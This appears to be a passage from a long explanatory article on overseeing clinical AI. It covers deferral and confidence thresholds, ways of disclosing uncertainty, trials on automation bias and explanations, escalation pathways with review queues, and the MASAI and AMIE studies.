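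Learning to defer addresses this by using past cases to estimate whether the model or the clinician is more likely to be right. The best-known medical example is CoDoC (complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians), which Dvijotham and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. It works alongside an existing diagnostic model. For each past case, developers need the model's confidence score, the clinician's own opinion and the true diagnosis. CoDoC uses these to estimate at which scores to use the model's answer and at which to leave the decision to the clinician. Later researchers have extended the idea to several experts. One such system, cited in the tissue-detection paper *SCOUT* (2026), outlines structures in medical scans.

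The approach needs records of judgments clinicians made without the AI, which many hospitals don't keep. It also becomes outdated when the clinicians change. For example, a rule fitted to experienced specialists may send the hardest cases to a junior doctor on a night shift. If the AI's answer stands whenever the system doesn't defer to a clinician, nobody confirms those cases, so the AI is no longer only advising.

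### Testing a threshold before use

A hospital can choose a threshold without calibrated probabilities if the scores at least put the cases in a useful order. Qiu and colleagues propose a procedure for this:

1. Collect 120 to 300 local cases with known diagnoses.
2. Decide in advance to accept the top-scoring half, and fix the threshold at the score that achieves this.
3. Count how many accepted diagnoses were right, and calculate how low the true rate could plausibly be.
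4. If this lower limit is at least 95%, use the threshold. If not, repeat the test with five-run agreement, and if that fails too, refer every case to a clinician.

The order of the steps matters because if the hospital instead searches the same cases for the threshold that lets it accept the most cases, it is likely to pick one that did well by luck and will do worse on new patients.

For the third step, Qiu and colleagues use the one-sided Wilson lower bound. With *m* accepted cases, an observed success rate *r* and *z* = 1.645 (for 95% confidence), it is

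[*r* + *z*²/2*m* − *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*m* + *z*²/4*m*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*m*)

If there are no mistakes, this simplifies to *m* ÷ (*m* + 2.7), so a system needs at least 52 accepted cases to pass even if it gets them all right. With one mistake in 60 cases, the observed rate is 98.3% but the lower bound is 92.9%, so the system fails.

Qiu and colleagues tested the procedure on four sets of cases. They randomly split each set 200 times, each time using one part to set the threshold and the other to check it.

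| Cases | Correct overall | Correct in the top-scoring half | Trials in which a single run passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 551 with seven acute conditions (MIRA-v2) | 84.0% | 98.9% | 98% |
| 599 with four causes of abdominal pain | 81.5% | 96.7% | 17.5% |
| 274 from nine specialties | 48.2% | 55.5% | 0%, even with a limit of 90% |
| 181 with liver cancer | 92.3% | 98.9% | 28% |

For abdominal pain, most trials that failed with a single run passed with five-run agreement. In 3.5% of the trials, the procedure approved a threshold that then missed the 95% standard on the remaining cases. The test is hard to pass when there are few cases. For liver cancer, the model made one mistake among 91 accepted diagnoses, but each trial used only about 60 accepted cases to set the threshold, so a single mistake among them was enough to fail.

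Whether repetition helped depended on the cause of the model's mistake. One patient had an inflamed gallbladder with an unusual ultrasound result. The model diagnosed biliary colic (pain from gallstones without inflammation) in the first run and the right disease in the other four, so repetition corrected the mistake. The evidence-sufficiency score in the first run was high, at 0.853, because the evidence was sufficient. The software scores the evidence without using the diagnosis, so it can't detect when the model has misread good evidence.

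Another patient had tuberculosis of the brain and spinal cord. In three of the five runs, the model ordered the test for tuberculosis, received a positive result and still diagnosed something else. In the other two, it didn't order the test and diagnosed a stroke. This is epistemic uncertainty: neither further tests nor repetition corrected the gap in the model's knowledge. Larger models did better on the cases from nine specialties, reaching 81% and 86% in the top-scoring half, but fell short of the limit.

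Removing the radiologists' conclusions from the liver cancer records lowered the success rate in the top-scoring half from 98.9% to 94.5%, and removing the imaging reports entirely lowered it to 84.6%. Repeating the diagnosis five times reproduced many of the same mistakes, because every run lacked the same information. Even with complete records, the model's overall accuracy only matched that of a simple search for cancer terms in the imaging reports.

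A different mix of patients had a similar effect. All the accepted liver cases had the more common of two cancers. When the researchers added patients until the rarer cancer made up more than a third of 514 cases, the success rate in the top-scoring half fell to 88.3%, even though the records were complete. A hospital that had approved the threshold on its earlier patients could not have detected this drop from the scores alone, so it would need to keep checking a sample of accepted cases after launch.

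All of these results come from replayed or reconstructed old records, and no clinician used the system to treat anyone. The same small LLM simulated the patient and the doctor, scored the evidence and judged whether the diagnosis was right. Its judgments of the diagnoses matched a larger model's in 99% of the MIRA-v2 cases, but in only 86% to 90% of the cases from nine specialties. One of the two lead researchers works for Mindray, a medical device company. Accepted diagnoses would also skip clinician review, which goes beyond advisory mode. A hospital that wanted to keep the system advisory could use the same score to decide which advice to show.

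### SCOUT

The SCOUT trial, unrelated to the paper on microscope images, tested selective review with clinicians. Its registration, National Center for Cardiovascular Diseases' *Scalable Clinical Oversight of Large Language Models Via Uncertainty Triangulation (SCOUT)*, describes a system that checks an LLM's classification of coronary heart disease with three signals:

- whether a different LLM agrees
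- whether the same LLM gives different answers when it repeats the task
- whether another model finds logical flaws in the LLM's reasoning

If the combined uncertainty is low, the system accepts the classification without review. Otherwise, a clinician examines the case and sees the results of these checks. Seven doctors at Fuwai Hospital, from junior residents to attending physicians, were to review 110 cases. The main outcome was review time, and the researchers also wanted to show that accuracy was not meaningfully worse. In the comparison condition, doctors reviewed every case with the LLM's answer and reasoning. The trial therefore compares two ways of checking the LLM and can't show how either compares with unaided doctors.

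The researchers presented the trial at the European Society of Cardiology's annual congress on August 29, 2026. Their talk was titled *Clinicians need to review only half of LLM outputs* (2026), and the full title includes the claim that this preserves diagnostic accuracy.

 

That conclusion rests on few cases. The registration describes each doctor as reviewing all 110 cases both ways, but it also assigns 54 cases to ordinary review and 56 to SCOUT. If SCOUT handled 56 cases and accepted half, the Wilson lower bound would be only 91% even if all 28 accepted cases were correct. If it handled all 110 and accepted 55, the bound would be just over 95% with no mistakes and below 95% with one. Having seven doctors doesn't help, because no doctor reviews the cases SCOUT accepts.

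## Telling the clinician how unsure the system is

Disclosure means showing the clinician how uncertain or reliable the system is on the case at hand. A hospital that can measure the system's uncertainty can use it to tell the clinician how far to trust the advice, instead of withholding the advice.

### What a system can disclose

Suppose software suggests pneumonia for a breathless 84-year-old. It could add any of the following.

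| Form | Example | What the clinician still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | "Correct in 85% of cases" | Whether this case is among the other 15% |
| Probability for this case | "Pneumonia, 70%" | Whether the 70% is calibrated |
| Verbal or coloured level | "Low confidence", or a red light | How far below the cut-off the case falls |
| List of alternatives | Pneumonia, heart failure, blood clot in the lung | Whether the right diagnosis is on the list |
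| Record on similar cases | "Correct in 62% of similar patients" | Whether those patients resemble this one in the ways that matter |
| Missing data | "Latest X-ray is three days old" | How much a new X-ray would change the answer |
| Explanation | The X-ray with the most influential areas highlighted | Whether the model used those areas sensibly |

Overall accuracy is the weakest of these because the figure is the same for every patient. It is also the most common in practice, according to *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

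A probability gives the clinician more information than a colour, but according to research cited in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), it helps people judge when to rely on the AI only if it is well calibrated. A colour is quicker to read but hides detail. If everything below 85% is red, 84% looks the same as 20% and different from 86%. Colours can also mean different things in different products. A clinician used to Penda's AI Consult, where red meant danger to the patient, could misread a green light meant to show high confidence as a sign that the patient is safe.

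A list of alternative diagnoses reminds the clinician to consider more than one, but the correct one may be missing. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes an experiment in which an AI listed ten possible diagnoses for each of 16 written cases. Eight of the lists omitted the correct diagnosis.

The reliability of the system's record on similar cases depends on how many there were. Five correct answers out of 8 and 500 out of 800 are both 62.5%, but the first result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 30% to 86%. Of the ways to disclose uncertainty, only naming the missing data lets the clinician see what to do next, which here is to order an X-ray.

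Software can also help with a difficult decision without stating its confidence. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) designed eight kinds of information to help doctors treat sepsis in intensive care, including unusual features of the case, what colleagues had done, and the patient's risk under the plan the doctor selected. When 25 physicians thought aloud while using them, some of this information led them to consider alternatives or resolve contradictions instead of simply accepting or rejecting a recommendation. The study doesn't establish that this improved their decisions.

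### When no warning appears

Software can disclose its uncertainty on every case or only when it passes a threshold. If the software shows a figure every time, most will be unremarkable, and clinicians may stop reading them, as they do with alerts. A warning that appears only in doubtful cases is easier to notice, but clinicians have to decide what its absence means.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the software attaches a warning to 150 recommendations, including 60 of the wrong ones. Of the 850 without a warning, 40 (4.7%) are wrong, compared with 10% overall, so a clinician who sees no warning can reasonably feel somewhat reassured. But clinicians may treat the absence of a warning as clearance and stop checking. The Nottingham mammography readers may have done something like this when they missed cancers that the AI had left unmarked.

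The next table assumes that clinicians catch half of all wrong recommendations if the software never gives warnings. If it does give warnings, the table assumes they catch 90% of the wrong recommendations that carry one and 10% of those that don't.

| | Missed despite a warning | Missed without a warning | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings in use | – | 50 | 50 |
| Warnings on 60 of the 100 errors | 6 | 36 | 42 |
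| Warnings on 20 of the 100 errors | 2 | 72 | 74 |

With these rates, warnings reduce missed errors only if they appear on more than half of the wrong recommendations. The 10% figure is deliberately pessimistic, and a hospital whose clinicians kept checking as before would benefit from even a weak warning. But few hospitals know how their clinicians respond when no warning appears.

The absence of a warning can also mean that the check failed or has not finished. Penda added its green tick because officers were waiting to see whether a warning would appear. The tick shows that the check has finished, but it also looks like approval, and Penda's reviewers found treatment errors in a third of the visits that ended with a green tick. With the figures from the example, a less misleading message would be "Check complete. About 1 in 21 recommendations without a warning is wrong."

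### A trial of two cues

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of disclosure with physicians. It comes from the team in Pakistan that had earlier tested flawed ChatGPT advice on 44 physicians. The researchers randomised 72 physicians with training in AI to work through six written cases with or without two cues. All of the physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three cases.

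Physicians in the treatment group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical benchmarks at the top of the advice panel, and a rating and a traffic light for the recommendation on the current case below it. According to the trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the software averaged confidence scores for the recommendation from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.

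| Light | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy |
| Orange | Above the benchmark accuracy but below 100% |
| Green | 100% from all three |

If the benchmark accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and produce a red light. Ratings of 100%, 96% and 95% would produce an orange light. A standard safety warning stayed on the screen even when the light was green.

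Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in, using much the same criteria as in the team's earlier trial. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval excludes zero, but the benefit could be very small. The effect may have been larger than average among physicians who opened the panel, since the others didn't see the cues.

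The trial can't show which cue worked, because everyone in the treatment group received both. The benchmark figure may have made physicians more careful with all six recommendations. The traffic light may have helped them choose which ones to check, or made them more willing to follow the sound ones. Any extra message might also have slowed them down. Separating the cues' effects would take four groups: one with neither cue, one with each cue alone and one with both. A fifth group with randomly coloured lights would show whether physicians were responding to the information or just to the interruption.

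The headline gain of 7.6 points also averages cases with sound and flawed advice, so a hospital that wants to copy the design can't tell from it alone whether the cues would help there. If the cues helped only on the three flawed cases, the gain on those was about 15 points. But a gain of 20 points on flawed cases and a loss of 4.8 points on sound ones would produce the same average. In a clinic where only 5% of the advice is wrong, this second pattern would lower the average score by 3.6 points, because the harm from red lights on good advice would far outweigh the benefit of red lights on the few flawed cases.

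The planted errors may have made the traffic light look better than it would in ordinary use, where it might turn red less often for ChatGPT's own mistakes. An LLM that would have diagnosed a case correctly has a good chance of detecting an error planted in the answer, but it is less likely to detect a mistake it would have made too. One of the three models rating the advice was GPT-5.1, which had originally produced it.

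The trial is also still a preprint. The team posted it on medRxiv on June 2, 2026, before peer review.

### The study of 272 people

Gurney and colleagues illustrate their article for doctors with a controlled study of 272 participants. They conclude that showing a system's record on similar past cases improved decisions, especially when the system was confident but wrong, whereas stating its overall accuracy did not.

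The participants were not clinicians. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) evidently reported the same study in *Beyond Predictions*, since the number of participants matches and four researchers worked on both papers. The researchers recruited American adults through Prolific, an online panel. Each participant looked at facts about 40 people in California, such as age, education and working hours, and judged whether each earned more than $80,000 a year. Participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, and could earn a bonus of up to $4.

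The AI was wrong about 8 of the 40 people. The researchers chose these cases so that the confidence figure was suitably low for four of the mistakes and misleadingly high for the other four. The last two columns of the table compare the odds of following wrong advice with the odds among participants who saw the advice alone.

| What participants saw | Correct answers | Odds of following wrong advice when confidence was low | Odds when confidence was high |
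|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – |
| Advice alone | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Advice and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% | 1.38 | 1.31 |
| Advice and confidence for this case | 82.5% | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| Advice and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 0.55 | 1.88 |

Only the participants in the last two rows did significantly better than those without AI. Participants who saw the AI's overall accuracy followed its advice more often than those who saw the advice alone, but their scores hardly changed, which supports Gurney and colleagues' conclusion.

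The record on similar people helped, but the plain confidence figure helped slightly more. Compared with advice alone, both displays made people significantly more likely to follow the AI when it was confidently wrong, so the results do not support the claim about confident mistakes in that comparison. The increase was smaller with the record on similar people than with the confidence figure, but that difference was not statistically significant.

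Behzad and colleagues selected the cases so that whenever the model's confidence was above 80%, its accuracy for similar people was too, so the accuracy figure was unlikely to help anyone spot a confident mistake. In a hospital, a model might be 95% confident about a patient with a rare disease but only 60% accurate for similar patients. The accuracy figure would then be the more useful warning, but the study didn't test such cases.

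Scores rose despite the AI's confident mistakes because it made them in only 4 of the 40 cases. On the 32 cases where the AI was right, both displays roughly doubled the odds that participants would follow it. A less well calibrated model would make more confident mistakes, and the same displays could then lower scores.

Earlier experiments found similar effects outside medicine. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), people switched to the AI's answer more often when they saw that its confidence was above 80%. High confidence encouraged people to hand the decision to the AI even when its answer was hidden. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) reports that showing people a prediction improved their accuracy, and that adding the prediction's uncertainty improved their accuracy a little more.

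The physician trial and the income study both suggest that people can do better with information about the case in front of them. Because overall accuracy by itself did so little in the income study, there is also some reason to suspect that the traffic light, rather than the benchmark figure, helped the physicians. This inference is weak because physicians with training in AI may react differently to a benchmark figure than members of the public guessing incomes. The income participants also had 10 practice cases and constant feedback, so they could learn when the display was reliable, whereas doctors often find out weeks later, or never, whether the advice was right.

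It is unclear whether the traffic light made physicians more likely to accept errors that the three models had missed. The registry entry lists the effect of different confidence signals as a secondary question, and an answer would be at least as useful as the average score.

### Do explanations protect against wrong advice?

An explanation might reveal a mistake that a confidence figure would not. If the software highlights a patient's bones when it diagnoses pneumonia, a doctor could conclude that the diagnosis is not based on the lungs.

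Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with a deliberately biased model's predictions. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

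Accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by about 2 points, which could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The interval is consistent with a moderate benefit, but not with one large enough to cancel the harm. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians mostly failed to use this evidence that something was wrong.

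Later evidence is mixed. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when a heatmap also showed which areas influenced the prediction. However, 31% of the decisions they changed because of the heatmap were changed for the worse. The review also found that clinicians generally rate such heatmaps as understandable and trustworthy, but these ratings are poor evidence that a heatmap will protect patients.

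*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* argues the opposite, citing a study by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with heatmaps than with the AI's answer alone. It also argues that we rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't match how the experts reached their conclusions.

This study's results may differ from Jabbour's because the clinicians had to use the highlighted area differently. A radiologist can judge whether the marked spot contains a lesion. In Jabbour's experiment, hospital clinicians who were not radiologists had to notice that the highlighted features were irrelevant and then infer that the diagnosis was unreliable. If so, explanations should help most when they point to evidence that the clinician can assess directly. Nobody seems to have tested this by varying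 the explanation while keeping the clinicians and the errors the same.

An explanation can also make wrong advice more persuasive, an effect that *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls the "white box paradox". Clinicians sometimes see this risk. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* reports that when designers of a tool for setting ventilators proposed explaining its model through simple rules, the physicians in their workshop unanimously wanted the rules removed. One wrote "False security", and the physicians worried that less experienced colleagues would learn wrong or unvalidated rules.

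### Who carries the burden

One could argue that software should stay silent when it isn't sure, because disclosing uncertainty passes the hardest cases to the person with the least time. If a doctor sees 30 patients a day, 15% of the recommendations carry a warning and each warning takes four minutes to check, the warnings add 18 minutes to the day. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites research in which explanations supported less experienced staff and helped with ambiguous cases but also required more effort. A warning may also shift blame to the doctor, since the vendor can point out that the screen said "low confidence" when the doctor went ahead.

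But uncertain advice is often right. In Qiu and colleagues' test on seven acute conditions, 275 diagnoses fell below the cut-off, of which about 190 were right and 85 wrong. A hospital that hid all of these from its clinicians would withhold more right suggestions than wrong ones.

Whether those suggestions would help depends on how accurate the clinicians are without them. Suppose the clinicians would diagnose 70% of the 275 patients correctly on their own, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. They would be wrong in 57 of the 190 cases the model got right, and right in about 60 of the 85 it got wrong. In the experiment on LLMs and false reliance, the 46 physicians changed their answers about 64% of the time when the advice was right and they were wrong, and 35% of the time when the advice was wrong and they were right. If these clinicians did the same, showing them the advice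 would correct about 37 diagnoses and spoil about 21, a net gain of 16.

If the clinicians would be right 90% of the time on their own, the same calculation gives 12 wrong answers corrected and 27 right answers spoiled, a net loss of 15. So the same uncertain suggestion could help a clinical officer working alone but mislead a specialist. A good warning should improve both results by making clinicians less willing to give up a right answer, but it might also make them ignore more right advice. The calculation ignores the time clinicians spend and treats all mistakes as equally harmful.

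The hospital can reduce the burden by including an action in the warning where possible. A doctor can read "Low confidence: no potassium result since Monday" in a few seconds and see which test to order. "Low confidence: few similar patients in the training data" is just as accurate, but it doesn't suggest an action, and a junior doctor on a night shift may know too little about the disease to make up for the model's weakness.

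## Who reviews an escalated case, and what happens if nobody does

Escalation means sending a case to an additional or more senior reviewer under a stated rule. A junior doctor who sees a low-confidence warning on a night shift may need such a reviewer. The mandatory red alerts in AI Consult went back to the officer who had written the plan, so they were not escalation in this sense.

A hospital has to settle six things before it can rely on an escalation pathway.

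| Part | What the hospital decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which cases go to a reviewer | No kidney test in the past three months |
| Person called | Who receives the case, and who is next in line | The pharmacist on duty, then the senior doctor on call |
| Information sent | What the reviewer sees | The recommended dose, the patient's weight and the date of the last kidney test |
| Time limit | How long the reviewer has | Until one hour before the next dose |
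| Default | What happens to the patient if nobody answers in time | The nurse holds the dose and calls the senior doctor |
| Record | What the log keeps | Who answered, when, and what they decided |

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes two services that handle review differently. Alan, a telehealth company, assigns a general practitioner to every conversation with its chatbot, Mo. The doctor must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can stop the chat and take over. ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, passes questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. Voting protects against one person's mistake, but each midwife may leave the question to the others. Alan's time limit protects the patient only if somebody has decided what happens when the doctor misses it.

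The reviewer also needs to see more than the software's summary. In one of Vedadi and colleagues' test cases, an AI system left the patient's upper right abdominal pain out of its note and then rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. The reviewing physician could have found the missing symptom in the full conversation, which was also on the screen.

### Choosing the trigger

| Trigger | Example | What it misses |
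|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | The model's confidence is below the limit | Mistakes the model makes confidently |
| Severity of possible harm | Any advice to send home a patient with chest pain | Frequent mistakes that each do little harm |
| Disagreement | The radiologist sees nothing, but the AI marks a lump | Mistakes the clinician and the AI both make |
| Missing data | There is no kidney result | Results that are present but wrong |
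| Clinician's request | A nurse thinks the patient looks worse than the chart suggests | Cases that don't worry anybody |

Each trigger misses different cases, so a hospital will usually want several, including at least one that doesn't depend on the model's confidence. In a simulation by Qin and colleagues, whenever a patient's oxygen level fell below a set value, the software had to consult an expert and also switched to a conservative treatment. This combines a severity trigger with a default that starts immediately. But the expert was another model, so the simulation can't show how long a patient would wait for a person.

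Disagreement is the oldest trigger for escalation. In most organised European screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and disagreements usually go to consensus or arbitration, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading*. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 12 German screening sites that added disagreement with an AI system as a trigger. Each radiologist first read the mammogram without the AI's help on that image. If the radiologist called it normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software showed an alert marking the location, which the radiologist had to accept or reject.

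Among the 260,739 women screened with AI support in the study, 3,959 examinations met the AI's criterion, and the software showed an alert for 2,233 of them. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Some of these cancers might have been found anyway, because a second radiologist also read each mammogram.

Under this arrangement, the radiologist who missed the finding also decides whether to dismiss the alert, and radiologists dismissed 1,156 alerts. The ScreenTrustCAD study used a stricter rule. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the study sent any examination with an AI score above a set limit to the consensus conference, even if no radiologist had selected it. This rule stops one radiologist from dismissing an alert alone, but it requires more conferences.

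The German figures also show why clinicians need a way to escalate cases that the software considers safe. In the AI-supported group, clinicians referred 8,032 examinations to a consensus conference although the AI had tagged them as normal. Only 20 of these women had cancer, about one in 400, compared with about one in five after an accepted alert. Without the clinicians' referrals, however, those 20 cancers would not have been found until later.

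### A missing kidney result

Suppose an 81-year-old arrives at 9 p.m. with a blood clot in the leg. The software recommends enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner, every 12 hours. The kidneys remove this drug, so doctors usually give it only once a day to patients with severe kidney disease to reduce the risk of dangerous bleeding. This patient's record has no recent kidney test result.

The missing result triggers escalation to the night pharmacist, and the doctor orders a blood test. The first injection is the same with either schedule, so the doctor gives it straight away. The pharmacist has until 9 a.m., when the second injection would be due, to check the result and confirm or change the schedule. But the pharmacist is covering several wards and never opens the message.

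| Default at 9 a.m. | If the kidneys are healthy | If the patient has severe kidney disease |
|---|---|---|
| The software releases the second injection | The patient gets the right treatment | The patient may bleed |
| The nurse holds the injection until somebody answers | The clot may grow during the wait | No harm until 9 p.m., when the next injection is due |
| The software calls the senior doctor at 8 a.m., and the nurse holds the injection until the doctor decides | A short delay at most | The doctor sees the result and changes the schedule |

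The first default undoes the safeguard because it releases the injection only when nobody has checked the kidneys. Silence also counts as approval under this default, so the injection becomes a delegated action on the scale Liu and Liu propose.

Escalation with this default can be worse than no escalation. Suppose 100 such cases include 20 patients with severe kidney disease, and ward doctors would notice half of them without an escalation pathway. Ten patients would then get the wrong schedule. With the pathway, the ward doctors see "Sent to pharmacist" on the screen and stop checking. If the pharmacist reviews 70 of the 100 cases in time and makes no mistakes, about six patients get the wrong schedule. If the pharmacist reviews only 40, about twelve do.

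Holding the treatment isn't always a safe default. A patient can usually wait an hour for a new cholesterol drug, but one with sepsis may not be able to wait that long for an antibiotic. The hospital therefore has to choose a default for each kind of recommendation, ideally one that would be acceptable whatever the reviewer later finds.

### How many reviews a day

The time a hospital needs for escalated cases is:

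hours of review per day = cases per day × share flagged × minutes per review ÷ 60

If 12% of 400 daily cases are flagged and each takes 6 minutes to review, reviewers need 4.8 hours a day to get through 48 cases. If 30% are flagged, they need 12 hours for 120 cases.

The wait for a review grows much faster than the workload. Suppose one reviewer works an eight-hour shift and can finish ten cases an hour. If cases arrive at random and reviews vary in length, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait in hours as

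*a* ÷ [*r*(*r* − *a*)]

where *a* is the number of cases that arrive per hour and *r* is the number the reviewer can finish. At 12% flagged, six cases arrive per hour, so the wait is 6 ÷ (10 × 4) = 0.15 hours, or nine minutes.

| Share flagged | Cases per day | Hours of review | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 48 | 4.8 | 9 minutes |
| 15% | 60 | 6.0 | 18 minutes |
| 18% | 72 | 7.2 | 54 minutes |
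| 30% | 120 | 12.0 | Keeps growing |

Going from 12% to 18% increases the work by half but makes the average wait six times as long. When several cases arrive together, a reviewer with little spare time takes hours to catch up. If the pathway has a 30-minute time limit, many cases at 18% will reach the default even though the reviewer has enough time in the day to see them all.

If 30% of cases are flagged and each review still takes six minutes, the reviewer has 40 cases left over at the end of the first day and 200 at the end of the fifth. To finish on time, the reviewer would have to cut each review to four minutes. Suppose 40 of the 400 recommendations are wrong, and that flagging 12% of cases picks up 24 of these and flagging 30% picks up 34. If the reviewer catches 80% of mistakes in six minutes but only 55% in four, the reviewer catches about 19 mistakes at either rate, even though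 flagging 30% requires 72 more reviews.

The threshold rule, 1 − *c*/*L*, treats the cost of a referral, *c*, as fixed, but in a busy queue *c* rises with each referral because every case also delays the ones behind it.

A hospital should also time the flagged cases separately, since they are likely to take longer than average. In Eisemann and colleagues' study, the median reading time was 16 seconds for mammograms the AI had tagged as normal, 30 seconds for untagged ones and 99 seconds for those that met the alert criterion.

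When software proves unreliable, the usual answer is to refer every case to a clinician. The procedure tested by Qiu and colleagues did this when imaging reports were missing. That is sensible for accuracy, but reviewing 400 cases a day at six minutes each takes 40 hours of clinician time.

### MASAI: one radiologist or two

In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, an AI score determined how many radiologists read each woman's mammogram. The trial randomised 105,934 women in Sweden. It is the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening with published results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

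In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), two radiologists read every mammogram in the control group without AI. In the other group, AI software scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations expected at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Readers could see the score and, at the end of each reading, turn on marks showing suspicious areas. They had instructions to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. In both groups, a reader could send a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists, who decided together.

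The latest results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues. They cover interval cancers, cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last round. The first two rows of the table come from Hernström and colleagues.

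| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists made 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. The ratio of interval cancers was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial doesn't show that AI reduced them. But an increase of more than 18% is unlikely, so the result is within the 20% limit the researchers had set in advance.

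MASAI tested the whole workflow and did not isolate the escalation step. The AI chose the number of readers, but it also gave them a score and marks on the image, so either the allocation or this extra information could explain the higher sensitivity. The trial also tested removing a reader as much as adding one, because every woman would otherwise have had two. Isolating the effect of the score-based allocation would require a third group in which the AI assigned one or two readers but showed them no scores or marks.

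The trial did have a clear default when the software failed to analyse an examination. The women whose 342 examinations were affected got standard care, meaning two readers. This worked because the clinics still had the staff for it. If a screening programme cut its radiologists' hours by 44% to match the lower number of readings, it would no longer have enough staff for two readers when the software was down.

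### Guardrailed AMIE: review of every case

Vedadi and colleagues' study tested a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) that could interview patients by text but had to avoid giving them a diagnosis or personal advice. After each interview, it wrote a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician with more than five years' experience then edited these and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation. Actors played the patients in 60 invented scenarios. For comparison, a group of less experienced physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did AMIE's job under the same restrictions.

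The reviewing physicians approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Independent physicians rated the overall quality of the reviewed result favourably in 68.3% of AMIE's cases, compared with 43.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 35.0% for the less experienced physicians. The clinicians in both comparison groups had not trained for this unusual way of working, so the results are weak evidence of how they perform in a clinic.

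The raters found little benefit from the physicians' review. The physicians' edits improved the quality of AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 cases and lowered it in 13. In 43.3% of cases, the raters thought the physician had not edited the patient message appropriately. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the two groups of physicians may have had different purposes, such as billing or clear communication with the patient. The reviewers also had no special training for the task. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a case is safe just because it has reached a physician.

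Review took about 40% less time than a full consultation by text in an earlier study. At that rate, a physician could do 50 reviews in the time 30 consultations take. But the reviewers found the work mentally demanding, partly because AMIE's notes were long.

Every case went to a physician, so the study tested mandatory review rather than escalation. In interviews, the reviewers said the system gave them too little flexibility to escalate the patient's care or contact the patient directly. They often edited the notes to recommend more urgent care, but their only formal choices were to send the message or request a follow-up. Some might have decided differently with more options, so the 93.3% approval rate partly reflects the screen's design. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

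### A benchmark for the decision to escalate

Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, tested whether an LLM recognises that a case needs a person, which the AMIE study left out. They wrote 40 short healthcare scenarios and produced ten versions of each. Some versions were complete, while in others a key fact was missing, an old summary contradicted newer information, two sources conflicted, or a warning sign arrived late. The model had to answer, ask for clarification, abstain or escalate.

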